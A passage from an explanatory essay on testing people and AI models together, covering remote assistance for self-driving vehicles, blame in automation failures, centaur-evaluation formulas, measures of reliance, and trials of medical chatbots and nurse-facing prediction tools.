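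How much a test shows about the software alone depends on which ability it measured. Waymo says that remote assistance is not designed for avoiding collisions in real time, which is plausible because an answer takes seconds to arrive. The low crash rate is therefore probably due mostly to the software, but completing the trips may depend more on remote help. Aurora's trucks are supposed to stay safe without an answer, but a truck that has pulled off the freeway has not delivered its load. To separate the software's contribution from that of the remote agents, a company could publish how often an agent's answer changed what the vehicle did, or test the software on a closed course with nobody available to answer.

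People who worked only before a model was put to use, such as raters, pose a different problem because the finished model runs without them. Anyone can test a copy on a computer with no internet connection, and its score will be the same whether or not the raters are still working. In this respect, the score belongs to the model, unlike the Turk's victories, which depended on a hidden chess player.

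Guest nevertheless counts data workers as humans in the loop. The argument is that the model's good answers come from their judgements. A rater who picks the clearer of two answers thousands of times shapes every later answer much as a live operator would, but does the work beforehand. Companies also keep replacing their models, so a product may need new raters for as long as it is on sale. Guest adds that a chatbot's user may forget that workers are refining its output "in real-time or the recent past".

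The argument has the same weakness as Guest's claim that no machine can do without a human in the loop. Both count the people who made something possible as part of its operation. By that reasoning, a surgeon's old teachers are in the loop when she operates. The phrase "human in the loop" would then no longer distinguish a chess program from the Mechanical Turk, which is what a tester most needs it to do. Guest's "or" groups workers who act in real time with those whose work is already done, but in the imaginary strike only the first group can stop today's service.

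The argument is much stronger as a claim about credit and pay. A company that profits from a rater's judgement for years may owe her more than $16 an hour, whether or not she is a "human in the loop". The argument also fits services that depend on regular retraining, since a long strike by raters would eventually affect the results. Once a model is finished, though, the rater is more like a supplier than a human in the loop.

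### Who takes the blame

When a system is defined too narrowly to include the people who help it work, its failure can suddenly draw attention to them. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

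One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without a reliable reading, the automation gave the pilots primary control and stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up, but recovering from a stall requires pushing it down.

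The cockpit made this mistake hard to recognise. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with his control stick, and at one point one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its reading as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

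American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish attributes the focus on pilots partly to certification. Regulators certify an autopilot as software, and it counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 had no fault that the certification recognised, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame. A certificate covering the pilots and the automation together could have treated a stall warning that encourages the wrong action as a defect.

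The pilots are an imperfect example of people with little control. Elish herself says they should have had enough time and knowledge to recover, at least at first, so some of the blame was fair. Her claim must then be that they received more blame than their share of control justified, but she offers no way to measure blame or control. She also accepts that the pattern is not universal. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer and not the technicians, but by then investigators had spent months on the cause. Elish expects misplaced blame mainly in the first days after a well-publicised accident.

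The school bus incident in Austin followed that pattern. In its preliminary account, published on 3 March 2026, the NTSB said it was still determining the probable cause. Two days later, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet presented the cause as settled in its headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The agent gave a wrong answer, but other people had decided which questions the software would send, what the agent would see, and whether one answer was enough to move a car past a school bus. The senator asks in the report whether the agent had a US driving licence, although the report's findings connect foreign licences with Waymo's overseas staff, and this agent was in Michigan.

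Anyone judging such a service should draw the system's boundary in the same place for successes and failures. If the remote agents are outside the system, the agent's "No" was a bad input, and the software failed by acting on it. If they are inside, the "No" was the service's own mistake, and the agents also deserve part of the credit for the rides that went well.

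## How to measure a person and a model together

Anyone who tests people and a model together has to decide what counts as part of the system before the test begins. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) proposed a general method called "centaur evaluation", in which people and AI solve a task jointly. They mainly want to influence what developers build, because they think benchmarks without people encourage systems that replace people. But the method is just as useful to someone who only wants to know how well a person and a model will perform together.

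### Setting up the test

The designer of a joint test has to specify three things, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a web page about the project:

- the human, meaning who takes part and what training they may have;
- the interface, meaning what the person and the model can each see and do, and how they submit their work;
- the scoring, including any limits on time and computing.

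A result from testing a model with one group of users may not hold for other users, a different interface or a different time limit. If a firm tests a chatbot with its tax advisers, for example, trainees may gain more from it than partners. Advisers who can see the chatbot's sources may catch more of its mistakes than those who see only its answers, and a five-minute limit may leave no time to check anything.

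Who takes part in a test affects the result, even when the task stays the same. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review of 420 papers, found that crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. Crowdworkers are among the easiest participants to recruit, so a test that relies on them may understate how much a model would help a firm's own staff.

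### Augmentation and synergy

Haupt and Brynjolfsson summarise a joint test with a formula that economists use for factories, where output depends on capital and labour:

Y = f(K, L)

Y is performance on the task, K is the computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. Each model has its own function f. Joint performance is f(K, L), and setting K or L to zero gives the two baselines:

- human-only performance, f(0, L);
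- model-only performance, f(K, 0).

Augmentation is the gain over the person alone, and synergy is the gain over whichever of the two does better alone:

augmentation = f(K, L) − f(0, L)

synergy = f(K, L) − max(f(0, L), f(K, 0))

A pair can therefore show augmentation without synergy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tasks from the same set of experiments that show the difference. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with the last two columns in percentage points.

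| | Person alone | Model alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |

A researcher who never tested the model alone would conclude that the hotel reviews were the greater success, even though the model would have done better there without the person. Most researchers leave that test out. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in *AutoAnalysis* included a score for the AI alone.

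Augmentation is the right measure when a person has to make the decision anyway, for example because the law requires it, while synergy is the right measure for deciding whether to combine a person and a model at all. Synergy is a poor measure for choosing between models. Suppose people alone score 75, model A scores 88 alone and 90 with a person, and model B scores 70 alone and 85 with a person. B has more synergy (10 points against 2), but the pair with A scores higher. Ranking models by augmentation avoids this problem, because the same human-only score is subtracted for every model.

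Vaccaro and colleagues combine studies that use different scales by dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. The result is Hedges' g, and a g of 0.5 means the pair did better by half a standard deviation. They reverse the sign for measures where lower is better, such as errors or completion time. They warn that putting speed and accuracy on the same scale does not make a gain in one equivalent to a gain in the other for someone making a practical decision.

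### The value of another minute

The formula also gives the marginal value of human time, ∂f/∂L, which is how much performance rises with one more minute of a person's work. Suppose the firm's chatbot answers 80 per cent of tax questions correctly on its own, 86 per cent when an adviser spends ten minutes on each answer, and 87 per cent when she spends twenty. Her first ten minutes add 0.6 points a minute and the next ten only 0.1. The average over all twenty minutes, 0.35 points a minute, greatly overstates the value of the second ten.

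If a minute of the adviser's time costs w and a unit of computing costs r, the firm should buy more of her time rather than more computing as long as (∂f/∂L)/w is larger than (∂f/∂K)/r. A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes measuring how the value of an extra hour of human labour changes with each new generation of models.

Testing with only one budget for the person and one for the model can also distort the baselines. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that a score at one fixed level of spending is unsatisfactory if performance keeps rising as spending does. The blogger joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, gives the example of PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI agents tried to replicate machine-learning papers. People with doctorates scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they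 had four times as long. In a joint test, a small computing budget lowers the model-only baseline, which can make the person and model look synergistic when the model alone would have beaten them with a larger budget.

Measuring the whole curve is expensive because each time limit requires new participants or more time from the same ones. L also gives every minute equal weight, although a partner's minute may be worth several of a trainee's. Researchers therefore have to estimate f separately for each kind of user.

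### Why a better model can make a worse pair

Nobody can calculate the joint score from the model's score alone, because it also depends on which advice the user follows. Take questions that each have one right answer, and define:

- a, the model's accuracy;
- p, the chance that the user follows the model's advice when it is right;
- q, the chance that she follows it when it is wrong;
- u, her chance of being right when she sets right advice aside and works out the answer herself;
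- v, the same chance when she sets wrong advice aside.

When the model is right, the user succeeds by following it, or by setting it aside and reaching the right answer herself. That contributes a[p + (1 − p)u]. When the model is wrong, she succeeds only if she sets its advice aside and then gets the answer right, which contributes (1 − a)(1 − q)v. Adding the two gives:

joint accuracy = a[p + (1 − p)u] + (1 − a)(1 − q)v

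A benchmark measures only a. In an invented example with 10,000 questions, the first model has a = 0.80, p = 0.90 and q = 0.30. The second is slightly more accurate, but its mistakes are harder to spot, so a = 0.82, p = 0.95 and q = 0.90. For both, u = 0.50 and v = 0.60.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone is right | 8,000 | 8,200 |
| User follows right advice | 7,200 | 7,790 |
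| User sets right advice aside and is still right | 400 | 205 |
| User sets wrong advice aside and is right | 840 | 108 |
| Pair is right | 8,440 | 8,103 |

The first model and its users have a joint accuracy of 0.844, and the second model and its users have 0.810. The second model alone answers 200 more questions correctly than the first model alone, but the second pair answers 337 fewer correctly than the first pair. The second pair is also less accurate than its model alone. It would match the first pair if users followed about 59 per cent of the second model's wrong answers instead of 90 per cent.

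Subtracting the model's accuracy from the joint accuracy shows what the user contributes:

joint accuracy − a = (1 − a)(1 − q)v − a(1 − p)(1 − u)

The first term is the number of mistakes she corrects, and the second is the number of right answers she spoils. With the first model, she corrects 840 and spoils 400. With the second, she corrects 108 and spoils 205.

Users find it harder to improve a model's score as the model gets more accurate, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. A 99 per cent accurate model makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 questions. A user who overrides 5 per cent of its right answers, and answers half of those questions wrongly, spoils about 248. She would lower the score even if she corrected all 100 mistakes.

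### Counting when people follow advice

How often people follow a model's advice doesn't show whether they follow it when it is correct and override it when it is wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers a model that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow two-thirds of its advice. On 300 yes-or-no questions, the model makes 100 mistakes and people override it 100 times. They get all 300 questions right if they override exactly the mistakes, but only 100 right if they override only correct advice, even though they follow the model equally often in both cases.

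To measure reliance, researchers usually ask people for an answer, show them the model's advice and let them revise. Of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used a step-by-step procedure of this kind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four outcomes that can follow when exactly one of the two is right:

| | Person keeps her answer | Person switches |
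|---|---|---|
| She was right, the advice is wrong | correct self-reliance | over-reliance |
| She was wrong, the advice is right | incorrect self-reliance | correct AI reliance |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates a rate for each row. Relative self-reliance is the share of top-row cases in which the person keeps her correct answer, and relative AI reliance is the share of bottom-row cases in which she switches to the correct advice.

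These rates leave out cases in which the person and the model already agreed, because nobody can tell whether the person would have followed the advice if they had disagreed with it. p and q include those cases if they count every final answer that matches the advice. If an adviser and a chatbot independently make the same mistake, the pair's accuracy falls even though the chatbot misled nobody. Researchers therefore need the joint score to judge the pair and the rates to judge the effect of the advice.

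Asking people to answer before they see the model's advice may also change how they behave. Someone who has committed to an answer may be slower to abandon it than someone who asks a chatbot before thinking about the question, as many people do at work. A test that shows the advice from the start is more realistic for people who ask the chatbot first, but it doesn't directly record what they would have answered alone.

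A questionnaire about trust cannot replace these counts. Raees and Papangelis explain that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, and that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust. Their review found no agreed metric for appropriate reliance, which makes studies hard to compare.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds an upper benchmark, the score someone would get by making the best possible use of the information in both the person's own predictions and the model's advice. If a pair does no better than the model alone and scores far below this benchmark, a better interface could help. If the pair scores close to the benchmark, the person's predictions probably add little information to the model's advice.

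### What happened when researchers updated the model

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that produced a reversal like the one in the invented example. The researchers hired online workers to play a game in which they decided whether objects were defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended an answer. A player earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. She could instead press "compute" to get a perfect answer, but then she earned nothing.

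Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so a player who always accepted its answers would break even on average (0.80 × 4 = 0.20 × 16). To make money, players had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. The true answers were random, so players could not become experts at the task itself.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. For some players, Marvin now made only some of its old mistakes and no new ones, for example failing only on small blue squares, and their scores improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right, and they scored lower than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80 per cent.

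The payoffs made this result likely. A player who knew exactly when Marvin would fail would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. The update could therefore add at most 0.2 cents per object, while each new mistake a player accepted cost her 16 cents. Scores stabilised again as players learned the new pattern, so testing immediately after an update may exaggerate the lasting harm. The experiment is still good evidence that a more accurate model can make a pair perform worse for a while.

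Bansal and colleagues also proposed a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new model also gets right. Developers can calculate it without any users. For a simple model that predicted deaths in hospital, retraining on 5,000 examples instead of 200 improved its predictions, but the compatibility score was only 40 per cent. Adding a penalty for new mistakes during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

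*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, a later paper by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), provides weaker evidence. They trained models to benefit a user who either accepts a recommendation or solves the problem herself. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 1 point, and solving the problem herself always succeeds but takes effort worth half a point. A rational user then accepts only recommendations with at least 75 per cent confidence. The model's accuracy below that level doesn't affect the result, so a developer could give up some of it to improve the recommendations she will accept.

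Training for this purpose usually raised the pair's expected score, which depends on the model's confidence, but often lowered the score the pair would have earned on the actual outcomes. For one model predicting hospital deaths, the expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while the score on actual outcomes fell from 0.800 to 0.765. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites this paper as showing that people struggle to predict complex models. But the cited paper used equations to simulate users who were always rational, so the 2019 game supports that point better.

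Later researchers have looked at how to manage updates. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusts the penalty for new mistakes to each user, since a mistake matters more to someone who often meets that kind of case. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites others' findings that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, which would raise q in the formula. It also cites findings that telling users about an update can help repair trust after failures.

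### What to measure besides accuracy

Kulveit and colleagues want evaluators to measure the effects on the person and the quality of the collaboration as well as the result. Their metrics fall into three groups:

| Group | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Performance on the task | quality, time and resources, stability across conditions, novelty |
| Effects on the person | satisfaction, learning, mental effort, appropriate reliance, sense of control |
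| Collaboration | time spent communicating, shared understanding, response to the partner's needs, recovery from mistakes |

Time is easy to record, and saving it can justify using a model that leaves accuracy unchanged. Measuring learning requires testing people without the model before and after the session, because good results with the model can hide a loss in learning, as they did in the Turkish school experiment. Mental effort and the sense of control are harder to measure because the measurements mostly depend on what people report. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also recommends measuring objective performance and recovery from errors, as well as confidence and trust.

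The most useful measures depend on the work. Kulveit and colleagues would prioritise smooth turn-taking when someone programs alongside a model. When a person edits a model's draft, they would look at how much better the result is and how easy it was to revise. For decisions made with advice, they emphasise whether people override the recommendations they should. For supervision, they emphasise how many errors people detect and how long they can keep paying attention.

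This flexibility is sensible, but a company with 13 metrics to choose from could publish only the three that make its product look good. Evaluators can prevent this by naming the main measure before the test and reporting it whatever the result.

### Three tiers of testing

Kulveit and colleagues do not propose a joint test for every version of a model. They recommend three tiers:

1. Standalone tests, which are fast and cheap, for screening basic capabilities.
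2. Tests with simulated users, for trying out ways of working together.
3. Tests with real participants, which are slower and more expensive, for systems close to release or for establishing how well pairs do in a new field.

A proposed first joint test uses real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects. It would have four conditions: a person alone, a model alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. The first two conditions give the separate scores, f(0, L) for the person and f(K, 0) for the model. The other two give joint scores that differ only in the interface, so comparing them would show how much the result depends on how the pair works together. Researchers would record how many issues were resolved in each condition, how long the work took, and whether people accepted the right suggestions.

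*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second kind. Models either did seven work tasks themselves or wrote guidance for a weaker model that did them. The rankings for the two roles were only modestly correlated, and on five of the seven tasks the best model at doing the work was not the best at helping. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no guidance than with guidance from any of the other models. This is only indirect evidence about people, because a language model did the guided work and other language models judged the results.

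### Practical objections

The most obvious objection is that testing people and models together is expensive and slows development, because researchers have to get ethical approval and recruit and pay participants. Kulveit and colleagues reply that laboratories could share testing platforms and hire participants through specialist firms like those that recruit for clinical trials. They also cite LMArena, a ranking of chatbots based on public votes. LMArena shows that many people will take part, but its voters only choose between answers and do not complete a task with a model.

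Standalone tests can now be expensive too. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that 21,730 attempts at tasks by AI agents, using nine models and nine benchmarks, cost $40,000. That is still less than $2 an attempt, whereas a programmer paid $60 an hour for a two-hour task would cost $120 before any computing. So the tiers answer the objection better than the rising cost of benchmarks does. Researchers comparing several models can also save money by testing people without a model only once.

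People also vary much more than copies of a model do, which makes small differences hard to detect. The two pairs in the invented example differ by 3.4 percentage points. If individual users' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a study would need roughly 140 people with each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If everyone used both models, and the difference between a person's two scores had a standard deviation of 6 points, fewer than 30 people would be enough.

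Bansal's game illustrates a risk of testing each participant with both models. Someone who switches models brings habits she learned with the first, so the switch acts like an incompatible update. Having half the participants start with each model balances this effect but does not remove it. Kulveit and colleagues also note that some people are much better at working with AI than others, and they want researchers to measure that skill early.

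Reproducibility is a separate problem. Anyone can rerun a benchmark on a saved copy of a model, but people who have already taken a test bring that experience to a second attempt. Researchers usually repeat the study with new people from the same population, using the same instructions and interface. Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to publish logs of both failed and successful sessions.

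Even a reproducible result may not apply elsewhere. In *AutoAnalysis*, more than 90 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The tax firm therefore has good reason to test its own advisers instead of relying on an average. Vaccaro and colleagues have automated their review so it can add new studies as they appear, though they warn that the AI agents running it may miss studies or misread their statistics.

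Simulated users are cheaper and easier to repeat, but Kulveit and colleagues concede that those based on language models probably show too little fatigue, emotion, bias and variety. They therefore propose using them only for early screening, never as a substitute for real participants. In the invented example, if a simulated user followed 30 per cent of the second model's wrong answers, as people did with the first model, the second pair would appear to score 0.875 instead of 0.810, and a developer would choose the wrong model. A simulation therefore has to reproduce how often people accept each model's mistakes, and researchers can check that only by testing some real people on the same tasks.

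## What experiments find when people and models are tested together

To check how closely simulated users match real ones, researchers at the University of Oxford tested the same chatbots alone, with simulated patients and with members of the public. People did much worse with the chatbots than the other two tests suggested.

### Chatbots and medical decisions

In their study of large language models (LLMs), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults what they would do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario could indicate. In one scenario, described in the University of Oxford's *New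 study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant dealt with up to two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions in a response counted as correct if at least one matched the doctors' list.

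The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models. The table compares the results. The control group's score on conditions comes from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a German news report on the trial.

| | Models alone | People with a chatbot | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | 47% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

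The paper's abstract describes people with a chatbot as "no better than the control group" on both measures. This understates the result for naming conditions, on which they did significantly worse. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action.

Rebecca Payne, the general practitioner who led the medical side of the study, said in the university's statement that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous. The control group named more of the serious "red flag" conditions, which supports her concern. But people with chatbots were about as likely as the control group to choose the right kind of care, and most people in every group chose the wrong kind. The trial suggests that these chatbots were no better than a web search, but it is weaker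 evidence that they led more people to the wrong kind of care.

### Where the conversations went wrong

The fall from 94.9 per cent to under 34.5 per cent happened in two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69 per cent of conversations, a drop of 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

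The first loss came partly from what people told the chatbot. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Patients often do not know which symptoms matter, so doctors interview them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and a ready-written case the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

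The models also made mistakes. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the chatbot recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a participant in the UK.

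The second loss occurred because people were poor at picking out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. A much smaller study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), found a similar weakness. Five physicians saw clear differences in quality between three chatbots' answers to patients' questions, but ten laypeople rated all three about equally well.

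The earlier formula for joint accuracy treats the model's accuracy, *a*, as fixed. That is reasonable when the model reads a scan or a set of records. In a conversation, the user supplies the model's information, so *a* also depends on the user. In the Oxford trial, *a* fell from about 0.95 to 0.69 before users decided whether to follow the model's advice.

The comparison may exaggerate the loss somewhat. One matching condition was enough for an answer to count as correct, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to be right than a participant who named one or two. The participants were also not ill, and Bean and colleagues point out that the trial left out the urgency and stress of real symptoms, which could make people's decisions worse. But people know their own headaches better than a stranger's, and may try harder when their own health is at stake than when they are paid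 £2.25 to take part.

### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They gave it a scenario and told it to act as someone without medical knowledge, use everyday language and keep its messages reasonably short. It consulted each of the three models ten times about each scenario, for a total of 300 conversations.

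The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3 per cent, both well above the rates for human participants. Their choices were also much more uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in either all ten conversations or none.

The scenarios in which simulated patients did badly were not reliably the ones in which people did badly, so developers could not correct the simulated scores by subtracting a fixed amount. If the simulation had tracked people perfectly, a ten-point rise in the simulated score would have gone with a ten-point rise in the human score, a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.20 to 0.33 for the course of action, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, which means no relationship. These slopes are imprecise because there were only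 ten scenarios for each model, but all of them are well below 1.

The experiment does not show why the simulation failed. One likely reason is that instructing GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge does not remove what it has learned. The model may still pass on the symptoms that matter and recognise a good suggestion, the two steps at which people failed.

The models' scores on exam questions did not predict how well people did when using them either. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, drawn from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions about a condition, while people using it scored under 20 per cent on the matching scenario.

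### Newer medical chatbots

People took part in the Oxford trial between August and October 2024, and the journal published it in February 2026, by which time all three models were out of date. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, wants AI systems to go through something like the clinical trials required for new medicines. But unlike a medicine, a chatbot may be replaced several times before its trial is published.

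Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people will do any better with them. A more capable model could plausibly reduce the first loss by asking better questions. Evidence about this is still thin:

- **A newer product without users.** ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, directed patients to insufficiently urgent care in 52 per cent of emergencies, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The test had no participants. But in borderline cases the advice often changed, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. So the advice can still depend heavily on what a user happens to mention.
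- **Doctors with a newer model.** In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered 16 questions, saw the recommendation of a system based on Llama 4 Scout after each one, and could revise their answer. The title gives the main result. No group had guidelines or a search tool instead, so some of the improvement might have come from any kind of help.
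- **Real patients.** Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every chat. They never had to stop one on the preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. A chatbot that takes the history could deal with the problem of patients leaving out symptoms. But the study, which Google's parent company funded, had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients did better.

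A Chinese trial comes closer to repeating the Oxford one. Its registration on Syfrah describes randomly assigning laypeople to DeepSeek or an ordinary search engine, with further comparisons against the model alone and doctors' decisions. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* names Huazhong University of Science and Technology as the sponsor and lists the trial as completed.

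### Nurses and misleading predictions

In the Oxford trial, people often failed to use good suggestions. Participants in an experiment at Ohio State University had nearly the opposite problem and followed a prediction even when it was badly wrong. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods describe the experiment in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for every patient on a scale that runs from 0 to 10 in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI added:

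1. nothing;
2. a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
3. annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's condition;
4. both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants did well if they were more concerned about the patients who turned out to be emergencies and less concerned about the others. They did 53 to 67 per cent better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 per cent worse with the most misleading ones.

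The fall in concern can exceed 100 per cent because, according to the caption of their chart, the researchers divided it by how well participants without AI distinguished emergencies from other patients. Suppose that participants without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. If a misleading prediction lowers their concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 4, the fall equals the whole gap, or 100 per cent, and they are no more worried about that patient than they would normally be about a non-emergency patient. A fall to 3.4 is 3.6 points, or 120 per cent.

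The percentage compares the fall with the gap without AI, so it depends on how good participants were to begin with. If that gap were only 1 point, a fall of 1.2 points would produce the same 120 per cent. The percentage therefore does not mean that participants made more than twice as many mistakes.

Some of the damage occurred in cases that people handled easily without AI but the algorithm got wrong. The two had complementary strengths, which is the usual argument for combining them, but participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, so they lost their advantage in those cases.

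Adding explanatory annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone had smaller effects than predictions, in the same direction. Rayo says the prediction, shown on the screen as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had. A display with a less prominent prediction might therefore give a different result.

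### Joint Activity Testing

Morey, Rayo and Woods call their method Joint Activity Testing and have used it since 2020. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), testers must at minimum evaluate people and AI together and include cases in which the AI performs well, moderately and badly. They then report the results for each level of AI performance separately, because an average can hide a rare but serious failure.

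The nursing figures show how this could happen. Suppose that accurate predictions improve performance by 60 per cent and misleading ones worsen it by 108 per cent, which are the midpoints of the two ranges. If one prediction in ten is misleading and the rest are accurate, performance improves by 43 per cent on average. A hospital that saw only this average would probably buy the system without learning that it could make nurses miss emergencies they would otherwise have caught.

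But the hospital would also be wrong to decide on the worst cases alone, because rejecting the system would lose the benefit in all the other cases. On these figures, the average effect stays positive until about 36 per cent of predictions are misleading. The hospital needs to know how often predictions are misleading on its own wards and how much harm a missed emergency does there. The experiment cannot provide either number, since the researchers chose the cases to cover a range of AI performance.

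Most participants were students, and all rated records rather than caring for patients. A nurse on a ward can check the patient again, repeat a measurement or ask a colleague, so she has more chances to notice a wrong prediction. She also has more patients and interruptions, which could make her rely on the prediction more. The researchers argue that experience does not reliably protect people from AI mistakes, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to establish that.

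### When pairs gained and lost

A single trial may reflect one bad interface or one unusual group of users. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, as Hedges' *g*.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
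|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone (augmentation) | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy when the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Synergy in choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

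On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The strongest influence on that difference was whether the person or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to overrule it. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, so when the AI was better, the weaker of the two usually decided.

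People now use language models largely for writing and programming, so the results for creative work matter more than they did in 2023. About 85 per cent of the results came from decision tasks with set options, such as deciding whether a hotel review is fake, and only 34 came from creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The overall figure of −0.23 is therefore a poor guide to how well people do with these models. The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, although the difference from the decision tasks was statistically significant.

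Only three experiments in the review assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.87. The review excluded studies of tasks that neither the person nor the AI could attempt alone, although such tasks are an obvious place to look for synergy.

### Feedback and explanations

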